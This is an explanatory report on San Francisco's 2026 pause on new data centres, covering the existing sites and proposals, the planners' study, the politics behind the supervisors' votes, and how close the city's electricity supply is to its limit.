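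San Diego faced this problem in October. The Navy owns the 70-acre site near Old Town that prompted the city's moratorium, and KPBS described the measure as mostly symbolic there. President Trump has ordered the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to look for military land that could house data centres. San Diego's council responded by asking the mayor's staff to lobby Congress, and a city can do little else if a federal agency wants to build.

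The Cow Palace belongs to a state agricultural district, so even Daly City may have limited control over the site. San Francisco has no vote on the Cow Palace data centre that The Frisc reported on, but it can comment during any environmental review.

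## Which data centres does the city have, and what did its own study find?

San Francisco has three standalone data centres and an unknown number of smaller ones inside other buildings. The Planning Department studied the three in November 2026, acknowledged that it had no complete list of the others, and took no position on whether the city should allow more. The supervisors then extended the pause, mainly because of gaps in the department's information.

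### Counting the data centres

Published counts of the city's data centres range from three to 20. The highest comes from *Data Centers in San Francisco*, a listing on Inflect, an online marketplace for server space.

| Count | Who counted | What they counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | City planners, according to Maxwell | Standalone data centres |
| 6 | The San Francisco Standard, according to iXBT | Sites its journalists identified |
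| About 6 | The Frisc | Sites advertising server access for rent |
| 10 | CBS News, using the website Data Center Map | Data centres within six miles of the Cow Palace |
| 12 | The Frisc, using an online map | Data centres in the city, some possibly closed |
| 15 | Mission Local, using Data Center Map | Data centre campuses in the city |
| 20 | Inflect | Listings, sometimes several at one address |

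The planners counted buildings, while Inflect lists each operator separately. For example, Data Canopy and TPX Communications both appear at 630 Third Street, and Digital Realty and HorizonIQ both appear at 365 Main Street. Similarly, CBS News counted five data centres at 200 and 400 Paul Avenue, which the planners counted as two of their total of three.

Online lists can also be out of date. The Frisc found that there were plans for offices and shops at 630 Third Street, a two-storey building in the South of Market district, as recently as 2024, though there was no sign of work at the site. Shaolei Ren, who studies data infrastructure at the University of California, Riverside, told The Frisc that some data centres are small enough to go uncounted.

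The CBS News figure is not a count for the city, because it covers a six-mile circle around the Cow Palace that takes in several towns south of San Francisco and misses the city's northern edge. *Surveillance data centers are coming to San Francisco* (Valrey, 2026), an article in the SF Bay View newspaper, put two planned data centres in Bayview-Hunters Point. One of them, the Cow Palace proposal, is actually across the city's southern border in Daly City.

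The Frisc checked the lists against the regional air district's records, which confirmed that diesel generators of the kind used for backup were running in buildings that advertised server space. City planners could start an inventory with the same records and compare them with the electric utility's large connections. They would have to exclude hospitals and office towers, which also have backup generators, and they would miss any data centre without one.

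### The data centres already running

The Cambay Group, a Bay Area property developer, built 200 Paul Avenue in 1999, according to Data Center Knowledge, an industry news site. It became one of the region's main peering sites, where internet networks connect directly to exchange traffic. Digital Realty now runs it. DC Hub's *Digital Realty SFO10*, a profile on an industry data aggregator, lists its capacity as 14 megawatts. That figure is weak evidence because the profile does not specify whether it refers to the building's grid connection or the power available to customers.

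Digital Realty also owns 365 Main Street, near the downtown waterfront, which the hosting company AboveNet built in the early 2000s. It is probably the third standalone data centre in the planners' count. Maxwell places the other two on Paul Avenue, and Data Center Knowledge described 365 Main and 200 Paul as the city's two major colocation sites before there was a data centre at 400 Paul.

A smaller site operates at 274 Brannan Street, the former railway storage building. *Fortress Data Centers*, an entry in an online directory, lists three megawatts of power and about 105,000 square feet, of which 20,000 is raised floor for customers' servers. Because most of the building is not raised floor, its total area is a poor guide to how much computing goes on inside.

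The newest is NOVVA's data centre at 400 Paul Avenue, a 7.5-acre site next to 200 Paul. The Planning Commission approved the project in 2016, but the first nine megawatts did not come online until summer 2026. Cambay secured the city's permits, then sold the land to fifteenfortyseven Critical Systems Realty, a data centre builder from New Jersey, and CIM Group, an investment firm. Todd Raymond, fifteenfortyseven's chief executive, told Data Center Knowledge that the project was "essentially shovel-ready". The plan was for a two-storey shell of 187,000 square feet, with offices in two older buildings on the site. Mission Critical, a trade magazine, called it the city's first new colocation data centre since the early 2000s. Fifteenfortyseven thought another one was unlikely within ten years because San Francisco was so short of space and power.

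Data Center Knowledge also gave commercial reasons for the long gap. San Francisco had some of the country's highest electricity rates, and customers could rent space more cheaply elsewhere on the West Coast. When fifteenfortyseven bought the land, 365 Main was 80 per cent full and 200 Paul was 68 per cent full. Those figures are years old, but a freeze on new buildings does not stop companies from renting any space still empty in existing ones.

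The three sites with published figures, 200 Paul, 400 Paul and 274 Brannan, total about 26 megawatts. The city's total is higher because that figure excludes 365 Main and all the smaller sites. The Frisc wrote that the city already had several data centres big enough to be blocked by Ocasio-Cortez's proposed national moratorium if they were new, but none of these three reaches the bill's 20-megawatt threshold.

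### NOVVA's expansion

NOVVA's planned expansion to 36 megawatts, due by 2028, is now on hold, according to Maxwell. It is unclear how much of the expansion the 2016 approval covers. PG&E, the area's utility, had agreed to give fifteenfortyseven one 12-megawatt power line, and a second once PG&E had upgraded a substation. Together they would carry 24 megawatts, a third less than NOVVA wants. The 2001 rules required developers to disclose a building's design capacity to the Planning Commission. If the commissioners approved a smaller data centre in 2016, NOVVA might have needed a new hearing for the last part of its expansion even without the pause.

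Walton complained in Valrey's article that the project went through the Commission before most residents knew about it, and that nobody had consulted the community. The city's rules required a public hearing for a new data centre, so residents could formally object, but a hearing in 2016 was of little use to people who first heard of the project ten years later.

### The Dogpatch proposal

The largest known proposal in the city is for a 49.5-megawatt data centre in Dogpatch. iXBT reports that it was under discussion with Mayor Lurie's office, but names neither the developer nor the address. Sing Tao Daily's *東灣房產公司 擬金山建數據中心* (2026), a Chinese-language report that draws on the San Francisco Chronicle, gives the address as 1215 Michigan Street and names the developer as Nestory Park Capital, a little-known property company founded in the East Bay in late 2024. Sing Tao does not give the capacity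 in megawatts, but the two reports are almost certainly about the same project, since both describe a Dogpatch data centre in talks with the mayor's staff.

The site is four acres of industrial land facing the bay, a block from the redevelopment of a former power station. The crane and rigging company Sheedy Drayage owns the site and still operates there. Nestory Park's representatives and the lobbyist Boe Hayward met Ned Segal, the mayor's head of housing and economic development, to discuss permits. The San Francisco Focal's *SF Supervisors Weigh Data Center Moratorium Extension as Grid Nears Capacity* (2026) dates the talks to August. People familiar with the idea told the Chronicle that a single tenant would take the whole site and have offices there.

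Nestory Park's website advertises a San Francisco project of 160,000 square feet on 1.6 acres at an undisclosed location. The project could be on part of the Michigan Street land or at a different site.

State law may help explain the size. California treats a data centre's backup generators as a power plant, and the California Energy Commission has exclusive authority over thermal plants above 50 megawatts. A project between 50 and 100 megawatts can apply for an exemption, which sends it back to the local authorities, but a refusal can add years to the approval process. *SoCal's Data Center Capacity to Double in Next Few Years* (Trombola, 2026) quotes a property broker who says most projects in Southern California stay just below 50 or 100 megawatts for this reason. One of them, in Vernon, is also 49.5 megawatts.

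News reports on the Dogpatch proposal do not link its size to the state's threshold. The link is plausible, but the threshold applies to the generators, and 49.5 megawatts could instead be the power that the computers and cooling would draw. If the generators did stay under the threshold, the developer would not need the state commission's approval, so San Francisco's own rules would matter more.

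In September, Segal asked the Planning Commission to study what standards the city should use to assess data centres and perhaps limit them, according to an email that the Chronicle obtained. The mayor's staff had met a company that wanted to build a data centre weeks earlier, and Segal expected more inquiries in the next few years.

### The closed shopping mall

The proposal for the SF Centre mall is much vaguer. In June, KG Growth Partners, a Maryland company, asked the city's Department of Building Inspection what permits a data centre would need at 845 Market Street, according to World Journal. That address is the former Bloomingdale's, which takes up about 350,000 square feet of a mall that closed in January. The company said it was helping a prospective buyer. Maxwell (2026), in *Predictably, Someone Wants to Turn Part of SF’s Downtown Mall*, notes that a parody blog had imagined an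 AI data centre there a month earlier.

Jared Krieger, who runs KG, told the Chronicle that the project would keep the ground floor and other public floors open and put the technology upstairs and in the former service areas, unlike a suburban server campus. His client was a technology company that hoped to work with a well-known AI laboratory. The plans also included an AI exhibition, according to iXBT, and Krieger suggested a rooftop vegetable garden to help people who could not afford enough food.

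A mall's deep floors and few windows make it hard to turn into housing, but servers need no daylight. The buyer would still have to find enough electricity and deal with several owners and long ground leases. The city's school district owns part of the land, and a disagreement over the lease had ended an earlier attempt to buy the whole mall.

Even the scale is uncertain. The Bloomingdale's section is about a fifth of the complex, whereas Planetizen's *SF weighs putting data center inside abandoned mall* (2026) reports that a technology company might buy the whole building and convert a third of it into what consultants called a "regenerative urban energy center". None of these accounts gives a size in megawatts. By December a developer in line to buy the buildings was asking the public to suggest uses for them by the 15th (Barmann, 2026, *Submit Your Ideas For What SF's Shuttered Mall Site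 Should Become*), so a data centre is at most one possibility among many.

### The Cow Palace proposal

Global Stack, a company from Santa Ana, wants to build a 10-megawatt facility at the Cow Palace, just outside the city. Dan Kang, its chief executive, prefers to call it "emergency response infrastructure". He told The Frisc that it would keep first responders online when the power grid fails, and the plan includes a helipad and a parking garage. But in presentations to county officials elsewhere, the company also promised "world-class AI capabilities". If the site were in San Francisco, the pause would cover it regardless of how the company described it.

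A Global Stack spokesperson said that the Cow Palace was still evaluating the plan and that the company had no contracts. Global Stack has proposed similar buildings at other county fairgrounds, and Napa, Sonoma and Solano have turned the company down. Walton told Valrey that his office had contacted officials in Daly City and San Mateo County about the proposal, but a state board appointed by the governor makes the decision.

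### Projects on hold without applications

The city's planners reported in November that no data centre applications were pending, which weakens the city's legal claim of an immediate threat. Several outlets, however, reported that the pause stopped projects. Newman (2026) wrote in *San Francisco supervisors pass 45-day data-center moratorium* that the October vote halted construction of new data centres, including the one in Dogpatch.

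Both can be true, because a project can be on hold before its developer has applied for anything. No construction was under way in Dogpatch, where Nestory Park had met city officials about permits and a crane company was still using the land. KG had asked about permits for the mall, but iXBT reported in October that nobody had filed a formal application. The Cow Palace proposal would not go to San Francisco's planners.

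iXBT says that NOVVA had applied to expand to 36 megawatts, which appears to contradict the planners. Mission Local describes only a plan on NOVVA's website to add power through 2028. iXBT was summarizing other outlets' reporting and may have mistaken a plan for an application. Or NOVVA may have asked PG&E for more power or sought a building permit, which would go to a different city department. The simplest explanation is that the Planning Commission had approved the project ten years earlier, so NOVVA had nothing pending with the planners in November.

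The lack of applications is therefore a poor measure of developers' interest. NOVVA's remaining 27 megawatts and the Dogpatch proposal add up to 76.5 megawatts, nearly three times the combined capacity of the three running sites with published figures. Neither is certain to go ahead, and the Dogpatch developer had not yet begun the formal process.

### What the planners studied

The Planning Department's study was a quick survey of the subject, although Maxwell's headline calls it an environmental impact report. In California, that term refers to a formal review under state environmental law, which usually takes many months. City officials called the study preliminary and said it mainly identified questions for further research, according to Focal News.

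The planners looked at the three standalone data centres and discussed electricity, water, pollution and effects on nearby neighbourhoods. They also covered land use, urban design and economic development, according to KALW. They lacked significant information about how much power and water the existing sites used and how much they polluted. They were more definite about the grid, saying the city was nearing the limit of the power it could bring in, even without new data centres. The 50-megawatt data centre they used as an example is almost exactly the size of the Dogpatch proposal.

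The San Francisco Focal reports that the planners found existing data centres to be concentrated in Bayview-Hunters Point. Two of the three standalone sites are there, on Paul Avenue, but the finding may not hold for data centres in general. Many of the 15 on Data Center Map are downtown, and so are most of the addresses at the top of Inflect's list. The finding is still useful because the large buildings probably matter more to their neighbours than a few racks of servers in an office tower. But the city cannot say what share of its data centre power or diesel generators is in the Bayview until it has also counted the data centres that are not standalone.

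Walton raised unresolved compliance problems in committee, but World Journal does not specify which sites or rules were involved. The planners could not have learned much about Paul Avenue from the annual energy reports required since 2001. The data centre at 200 Paul opened before these reporting rules existed, although later alterations may have brought it under them, and NOVVA had been running for only a few months.

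The planners offered the supervisors several options:

- limit how much power a data centre may use;
- require extra utility assessments for larger projects;
- restrict standalone data centres in residential and commercial areas;
- make developers assess the effects on nearby communities;
- replace the 2001 definition of a data centre with one closer to the state's.

The third option could work against the purpose of the pause. If the city keeps standalone data centres out of residential and commercial areas, developers will have to use industrial land, much of which is in the southeast. Both Paul Avenue and Michigan Street are in Walton's district. Unless the Board also set limits on industrial land, the restriction would protect most of the city but steer new projects towards the neighbourhoods whose pollution prompted the pause.

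The supervisors had already excluded ordinary server rooms from the pause, but they would still have to decide whether to keep that exclusion in any permanent rules.

The planners did not say whether San Francisco should allow more data centres or whether the Board should extend the pause. They did not know how much power and water the existing data centres used, so they could hardly have estimated the effects of new ones with confidence.

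### The hearing and the extension vote

The Board's Land Use and Transportation Committee discussed the study on 16 November. Walton pointed to gaps in it, and members of the public also asked for more information. Some objected to pollution and to data centres being concentrated in neighbourhoods that already had more than their share of it. Others doubted that buildings with so few workers would bring many jobs.

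The main reservations came from organized labour. Rudy Gonzalez, who leads San Francisco's Building and Construction Trades Council, a group of construction unions, sent a letter that day opposing a permanent ban. Maxwell reports that Gonzalez wanted a path to approval for developers who met enforceable environmental and labour standards and paid for the infrastructure they needed. He also asked the city to treat large commercial data centres differently from small research and development sites, which the pause does not do. Walton acknowledged the unions' concerns and said he would involve them and community groups in writing the permanent rules.

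Gonzalez's position was compatible with a longer pause, since the city would need time to write the standards he wanted. Other critics objected to the delay itself. They argued, according to The San Francisco Focal, that a long freeze could deter investors and that the city could manage power demand through planning and upgrades, but no supervisor voted with them.

The committee recommended the extension, and the full Board approved it unanimously the next day. "We really don't know the impact of data centers to our communities," Walton said before the vote. He had said much the same at his press conference in September. The study had given the supervisors a clearer idea of what information was missing and included a warning about the grid, but it contained few new facts about the data centres.

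Using the city's ignorance as a reason to keep the pause is somewhat awkward, because some of the missing information was about sites that the city has regulated since 2001, and developers cannot make the planners collect it. If the planners return in 2027 without a proper inventory, the supervisors could use the same argument again. The argument was still reasonable in November, because the planners had had less than four weeks, and NOVVA's expansion was the only project with a reported size that clearly had city approval and might be delayed.

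Mayor Lurie's office declined to comment on the vote, but he signed the extension six days later. In a statement that Focal News published, he promised a policy that would keep electricity rates low, protect air and water, and support the technology that hospitals, universities and government rely on. His office said that the pause did not affect that infrastructure. That is true of existing data centres and a hospital's own server room, but October's ordinance has no specific exemption for hospitals or universities. If a colocation company wanted to open a new data centre to serve them, the city would have to refuse until the pause ended. Focal News expects the planners to bring the Board more detailed findings and proposed rules before the pause ends.

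## Who wanted the pause, and why did nobody vote against it?

Shamann Walton wanted the pause as a first step towards a permanent ban on new data centres in San Francisco. Three of the Board's more left-leaning members sponsored it with him. The other seven supervisors mostly vote with Mayor Lurie, and any three of them could have blocked the ordinance. None voted against it, most likely because they gave up little by agreeing to a 45-day study and data centres had become very unpopular.

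### Walton's case

Walton pointed to pollution and noise from data centres in other parts of the country, but did not claim to have measured any in San Francisco. He argued that the city did not know the effects of its own data centres and should stop approving new ones: "Until we know what that is, it needs to stop," he told Mission Local. Under the old rules, a project that met the criteria could go ahead, but Walton's position would make developers wait until the city was satisfied that data centres are safe.

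Walton also objected to how the existing sites got their permits. At his September press conference, which CBS News covered, he said the city had quietly approved the data centres on Paul Avenue under the 2001 rules. That cannot be true of 200 Paul Avenue, which is older than the rules, but few residents seem to have noticed when the city approved NOVVA's site next door.

His third point was that rules from 2001 could not regulate the technology of 2026. In La Nación's *Rebelión en San Francisco contra los centros de datos de la IA*, a Spanish-language report that draws on Politico, Walton describes the pause as a first step towards permanent restrictions. Maxwell (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, writes in *SF Supervisor Plans Moratorium on New Data Centers* that Walton had worked on the proposal for months and meant to follow it with a permanent citywide ban.

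A permanent ban is an odd goal to announce before the study of whether the city needs one. Walton seems to have softened by November, when he offered the building trades unions a say in the permanent rules, though those rules could still amount to a ban.

### Why the proposal came from Bayview-Hunters Point

Bayview-Hunters Point is a largely low-income and historically Black neighbourhood in the city's industrial southeast. PG&E ran a power plant there for decades until it closed the plant in 2006. Mission Local reports that heavy truck traffic still pollutes the streets near the Paul Avenue data centres.

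The neighbourhood's worst legacy is the former Hunters Point Naval Shipyard, where, after the Second World War, the Navy cleaned ships that had been exposed to nuclear tests and ran a radiation laboratory. Residents have fought for years to make the Navy remove the radioactive waste it left behind. Theo Ellington, who won the November election to succeed Walton, lives at the former shipyard and was a lead plaintiff in a federal lawsuit over it. The suit alleged that developers had built homes over toxic waste, and the developers settled for $6.3 million, according to Hoge in *Homegrown Theo Ellington goes to City Hall representing vast District 10*.

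The argument from history is that it would be unfair to put diesel generators near people who have already breathed the exhaust of a power plant and a truck route, even if each new building would be acceptable elsewhere. A data centre does not make buried radioactive waste any worse, but it adds to the pollution these residents have already faced. Walton said at the press conference that "our community should not, once again," carry these burdens, and that no other San Francisco community should either. Dion-Jay Brookter, the candidate Walton backed as his successor, said that most projects with environmental impacts end up in District 10.

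The argument has some force against the 2001 rules in particular, because they make the Planning Commission judge one project at a time, and none of the special findings for server buildings covers the pollution neighbours already live with. The commission could follow the rules and approve five modest data centres on one street without considering their combined pollution.

Some local opponents went much further. Valrey, writing in a newspaper that serves the city's Black community, calls the buildings "surveillance data centers" and links them to infertile bees and stillborn livestock without naming a study. The article also suggests that young men living nearby might lose fertility, but offers no support for this. Walton, whom Valrey interviewed, talked about noise, water and a lack of consultation.

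Geoffrea Morris, who lives in the neighbourhood, told CBS News that the industry had started in rural areas and was now moving into the city, as Walmart did. Morris also pointed out that even the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Those executives were worried about how fast AI was advancing, not about whether a server building suits Paul Avenue, but a resident could understandably connect the two.

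### The other sponsors

According to KALW, the co-sponsors, Connie Chan, Jackie Fielder and Chyanne Chen, agreed with Walton's case for updated rules on water, energy, pollution and noise. None of the three represents the Bayview. Chan's district is in the northwest of the city, and Fielder's includes the Mission, where she had recently challenged a technology company over its use of industrial land.

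These four were also the only supervisors to vote against Lurie's plan to allow taller and denser housing in the north and west of the city, the biggest planning fight of 2025. Evans reported in *Supervisors Approve Mayor’s Zoning Plan* that the plan passed by 7 votes to 4 that December. The pause needed nine votes, so its sponsors had to win over at least five of the seven colleagues who had outvoted them on housing.

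### The race to succeed Walton

Term limits force Walton off the Board in January 2027, well before the extended pause runs out. Ten candidates ran for the District 10 seat, and Mission Local (2026) asked the three with major endorsements or reported campaign money about a moratorium. All three supported one, but they wanted different things from it.

| | Where to pause | What should follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
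| Shamann Walton (outgoing) | Whole city | A permanent ban, later permanent rules |
| Dion-Jay Brookter | Comprehensive moratorium | A permanent ban, regardless of size |
| J.R. Eppler | District 10 | Standards for location and combined effects |
| Theo Ellington | District 10 | Local regulations that developers can meet |

Brookter argued mainly that the city had little industrial land left and should keep it for good jobs. He said data centres employ few people and mostly benefit investors and technology companies. If he is right, cleaner generators and better cooling would not solve the problem.

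Eppler, a small business attorney from Potrero Hill, made the clearest case for considering the combined burden of facilities. He wrote that several small facilities can do as much harm as one large one, so counting megawatts is not enough. He wanted developers to explain why District 10 in particular should take each project, and to offer the district a meaningful benefit in return.

Ellington's list was the most practical. It included environmental review, public disclosure of water and energy use, protection against displacement, and a requirement that companies pay the full cost of any power upgrades they needed. He had announced on Instagram that he supported a District 10 moratorium in the same week that Walton's plan became public, and he describes himself as the first candidate in the race to call for one.

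A pause limited to District 10 would have stopped both NOVVA's expansion and the Dogpatch proposal, but still allowed new data centres downtown, including in the closed shopping mall. That might have suited the technology industry, but it would also have treated the southeast as a special case, which is roughly how Ellington and Eppler saw it.

Ellington did not defend data centres, although he was the candidate technology donors backed. Mission Local reported that he had received thousands of dollars from Garry Tan and others aligned with the technology industry. Tan runs Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and has campaigned aggressively for more AI data centres. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen gave $500,000 to a committee supporting Ellington, according to Maxwell. Walton complained of "interests out there" spending heavily on what they wanted.

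Ellington won in November with 64.65 per cent. The city uses ranked-choice voting, in which the last-placed candidate drops out each round and those ballots pass to the voters' next choices. The count took nine rounds, so the figure is a share of the ballots still counted in the final round and overstates how many people put him first. Since the other two leading candidates also favoured a moratorium, the result doesn't show whether District 10 wanted one. At most, it is weak evidence that voters did not care most about an outright ban.

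### Chan against Wiener

Voters did have a choice on data centres in the race for the seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi had held for nearly 40 years. Connie Chan and State Senator Scott Wiener were both Democrats, but Chan supported Representative Ocasio-Cortez's proposed national moratorium and Wiener opposed it.

Chan told Mission Local (2026) that the country should stop building data centres until Congress passed comprehensive rules on the economic, environmental and safety effects of AI. That demand is much broader than San Francisco's pause, because it uses a halt in construction to force regulation of AI itself, while the city wants to know about the buildings' power, water and exhaust. In an advertisement that The Frisc described, Chan blamed AI data centres for rising utility bills and for displacing residents.

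Wiener wrote a state AI safety law and wanted data centres regulated too. He said he opposed a "data center Wild West" in which companies chose bad locations and drove up electricity bills. He objected to a blanket national moratorium because he thought companies would build overseas instead, where American regulators would have less leverage over them. This argument does not apply to the city's pause, because a company that cannot build in Dogpatch can go to another Californian city, where state law still applies. As a supervisor, Wiener had led the opposition to the 2015 housing moratorium in the Mission, but in 2026 he endorsed Ellington, who was promising a moratorium on data centres.

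Political observers thought the issue helped Chan. Jason McDaniel, a political scientist at San Francisco State University, told The Frisc that her opposition to new housing had put her in a minority, but that she could confidently say "not in my backyard" about data centres. Jim Ross, a political consultant, thought anything tying Wiener to large technology companies would hurt him. In August Wiener's campaign posted a satirical chatbot that imitated Chan, which gave her a chance to criticize him. Wiener shut the chatbot down and apologized.

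Chan conceded on 4 November, the day after the election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Wiener led by 55 per cent to 44 with about 57 per cent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, and Chan expected the final margin to be much narrower. The candidates were also divided by housing and Pelosi's endorsement, among other things, so the result is not a reliable measure of opinion on data centres. The district also excludes some southern neighbourhoods, including Visitacion Valley, near the Cow Palace. Still, a candidate who openly opposed a national moratorium won a district that covers most of San Francisco.

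### The doubters

The industry's main objection came from its trade association, the Data Center Coalition. Khara Boender, who handles the coalition's government relations, said the spread of local moratoria made long-term investment uncertain. According to La Nación, Boender added that most data centres support everyday internet services and that California already had safeguards on electricity rates and water use. These points address some of the sponsors' worries, but not diesel exhaust or the concentration of sites in one district.

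Local business arguments were narrower. According to World Journal, supporters of data centres told the Chronicle that a city full of AI companies should have some computing of its own, especially small sites for research and testing. The leader of the building trades council made a similar distinction in his November letter.

Some of the best reasons for doubt came from people with no stake in the industry. Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, told The Frisc that older data centres use from a few megawatts to tens of megawatts, while new ones easily use hundreds. Mark Specht of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, said that cities need some servers nearby because a film streamed to San Francisco from New York would play badly. Many of the new centres instead train AI models, which involves running thousands of chips at once for months.

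The Utility Reform Network, an Oakland group that campaigns for lower energy bills, backs several state bills to regulate data centres but was unconcerned about the ones already in San Francisco. Its spokesperson, Lee Trotman, said only that they used less energy and water than AI data centres. Ross said there was a data centre down the street from his office in Oakland, and that he knew what it was only because an acquaintance had worked on the permits.

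These comments make it hard to cite thousand-acre complexes in Ohio as a reason to fear the city's older data centres. They are less reassuring about new ones, because the Dogpatch proposal would be several times larger than any data centre in the city whose size is known. A group that watches utility bills also has no particular reason to notice the generators behind a building on Paul Avenue.

### The mayor and his allies

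Lurie said little about the pause beyond a short statement when he signed the extension. The Board was unanimous and could have overridden a veto. He could still have let both ordinances become law without his signature, but he signed them.

Lurie had reasons to be cautious about either backing or opposing the pause. City leaders wanted San Francisco to remain the centre of the AI industry, but his staff had asked for a study of data centre standards, and a pause gave the planners time to do it. Lurie had also endorsed Ellington, so fighting the pause would have set him against his own candidate in the weeks before an election.

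His allies on the Board were in much the same position. SFist's *Will Mayor Daniel Lurie Keep or Lose Allies* (2026) lists Stephen Sherrill, Bilal Mahmood, Danny Sauter, Matt Dorsey and Alan Wong as members of the dominant moderate bloc, and says Myrna Melgar, Rafael Mandelman and Chen often vote with them. Dorsey had endorsed Ellington, and Melgar had endorsed Brookter, who wanted a permanent ban. In KTVU's *SF voters satisfied with the city's direction, want more of the same* (2026), McDaniel called Sherrill and Wong reliable votes for Lurie. Both had to defend their seats on 3 November, four weeks after the first vote.

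The moderates had also voted to restrain a technology company before. In 2025, two weeks after the Board split over housing, all the supervisors backed Fielder's controls on outdoor laboratories. The controls were aimed at DoorDash, which wanted to test delivery drones at its property in the Mission, and the Teamsters union supported the measure, according to Davis Vanguard's *San Francisco Halts DoorDash's Drone Delivery Plans with New Legislation* (2025). The pause on data centres likewise combined industrial land, an unpopular technology and a promise to study the matter. The important difference is that DoorDash could still apply for permission.

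### What the polls found

More than 70 per cent of Americans oppose new data centres in their communities, according to a Gallup poll that The Frisc cited in the summer of 2026. Democrats were the most likely to object, but majorities of Republicans and independents did too. The Pew Research Center reported in September that 60 per cent said they would not be comfortable with a data centre opening in their area, according to KALW.

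Pew found fewer people uncomfortable with a data centre than the other poll found opposed to one, though one would expect the reverse. The questions or the choice of answers probably account for the gap, but neither news outlet gives the full wording or the sample size. Both polls were national and asked about data centres in general, and someone who pictures a windowless complex covering a square mile may not mind a nine-megawatt building. Still, the polls gave a supervisor in a heavily Democratic city little reason to vote no.

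### Evidence, feeling or a cheap study?

The Board had very little evidence about San Francisco's data centres when it voted in October, because the planners had not yet studied them. The supervisors knew that their rules were old, that two large sites stood in a neighbourhood with a long history of pollution, and that developers were making inquiries. Those facts make a decent case for a study, though it may have weaknesses in court.

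Much of the public comment expressed feelings about AI and wealth. Malik Seneferu, of a foundation named after a Bayview environmental campaigner, asked the Board on the day of the vote why it was not talking about community centres and schools. He said the city was becoming less for humans and "more for robots and billionaires", according to CBS News. McDaniel expected most people to judge data centres by their general feelings about AI, whatever the details of a particular building.

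Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor on the other side of the debate, reached a similar view. He described a meeting in Arizona where SpaceX offered residents a 40 per cent cut in electricity costs, lower property taxes and a data centre that would use no water, but the audience was still hostile. In Asianet Newsable's *Chamath Palihapitiya Warns AI Data Center Slowdown Could Be A ‘Disproportionate’ Blow*, he attributed the hostility to inequality and resentment of powerful companies. He may be right about Arizona, where the project was for six gigawatts, but residents can also refuse such an offer because they do not believe it. In the Bayview, people have a more specific reason to distrust official assurances, which is the shipyard.

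Walton probably gained the seven votes he did not start with because the pause had few drawbacks. It did not close any data centres or reject any applications, and it gave the mayor's staff the study they had asked for. A supervisor who voted no would have had to defend an unpopular industry on behalf of developers who had not yet applied for anything.

The Mission housing moratorium proposed in 2015 would also have lasted only 45 days, and it failed, but its opponents could name people it would hurt. KTVU's *Oakland City Council approves 45-day moratorium on new data centers* reported that, on the same night as San Francisco's vote, some Oakland residents urged their council to reject a pause, arguing that data centres would bring jobs. That council also approved its pause unanimously.

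The low political risk of voting yes explains the first vote better than the second. By the second vote, on 17 November, the elections were over and the supervisors were extending the pause by more than ten months. But there were still no applications, and the planners had just told the supervisors how much the city did not know about data centres. Even the building trades council objected to a permanent ban rather than a temporary pause.

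A ban would be harder to pass than the pause. As an ordinary ordinance it would need only six votes, but Walton will have left the board, so his three co-sponsors would have to find three more. Walton's successor wants conditions that developers can meet. The unions have already said no to a ban, and the mayor could veto one.

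## Would more data centres strain the city's power supply or raise bills?

One data centre of the size proposed for Dogpatch would not overload San Francisco's grid, but it would take a quarter of the spare capacity that the city expects to need for housing and electric heating. It would probably change household bills too little for anyone to notice, because PG&E spreads its costs over millions of customers in northern and central California. The effect could be larger if PG&E had to build an expensive new line for the data centre.

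### How electricity reaches the city

San Francisco has no large power plants. The Hunters Point plant shut in 2006 and the Potrero plant in 2010, according to PG&E slides in the files of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2012). Apart from rooftop solar panels and other small sources, the city now gets all its electricity from outside.

Most of the city's electricity travels up the peninsula on PG&E's high-voltage lines to Martin substation, at the city's southern edge. Cables then carry it to substations inside the city, which lower the voltage for the local circuits that serve buildings. By the time the city's power plants closed, PG&E had strengthened this route with a new 230-kilovolt cable from Jefferson substation, further down the peninsula, to Martin.

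Power also reaches the city through the Trans Bay Cable, which runs 53 miles under the bay from Pittsburg, in the East Bay, to Potrero substation. The cable can deliver 400 megawatts, which its operator, also called Trans Bay Cable, says is 40 per cent of the city's peak needs.

The two routes are not fully independent. In *Trans Bay Cable Dead Bus Energization and Load Restoration in San Francisco* (2012), CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, considered what would happen if Martin failed. The whole city would lose power, including Potrero substation, and the cable could not restart without help from PG&E. CAISO was then studying ways to restart the cable without that help.

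The city also owns dams and hydroelectric plants in the Sierra Nevada, known as the Hetch Hetchy system. The San Francisco Public Utilities Commission runs them and supplies city buildings and some private customers. It also runs CleanPowerSF, which buys electricity for more than 380,000 homes and businesses. According to a 2026 resolution of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, Hetch Hetchy and CleanPowerSF together provide over 75 per cent of the electricity the city uses.

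However, city-owned power has no separate route into San Francisco. In its 2019 study of public power, the utilities commission told the mayor that it relied on PG&E to deliver electricity to most of its customers in the city (SFPUC 2019). A data centre in Dogpatch would put the same load on the lines whether it bought power from PG&E or from the city.

### Is the grid nearly full?

The planners estimated in their November study that the lines can bring in at most about 1,000 megawatts. Peak demand reached about 800 megawatts in 2025, and the planners expected it to grow by as much as 20 megawatts a year. They thought a major new transmission line could take up to a decade, according to The San Francisco Focal's *New SF Report* (2026).

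That leaves about 200 megawatts, enough for four 50-megawatt data centres. On these figures, the grid could supply both NOVVA's expansion and the Dogpatch proposal, although Maxwell reported that new data centres would probably push it past its limit.

The planners' concern makes more sense over ten years. If demand grows by 20 megawatts a year, it will use up the 200 megawatts in a decade, about as long as a new line could take. A data centre would use up some of that capacity sooner. The table assumes that each project draws its full planned power when demand from the rest of the city peaks.

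| New data centre load | Spare capacity left | Lasts at 20 MW of growth a year | Lasts at 10 MW a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 MW | 10 years | 20 years |
| NOVVA's remaining 27 MW | 173 MW | 8.7 years | 17.3 years |
| Dogpatch, 49.5 MW | 150.5 MW | 7.5 years | 15.1 years |
| Both | 123.5 MW | 6.2 years | 12.4 years |

With both projects and fast growth, the city could run short of power almost four years before a new line was ready. At half that rate of growth, there would be time to build the line first. The 20 megawatts is the top of the planners' range, so the shortage is a risk rather than a forecast. Planetizen's *Strained electrical grid forces San Francisco to choose* (2026) quotes the planners' worry that large data centres could "crowd-out available capacity" for housing, commercial space and electrification.

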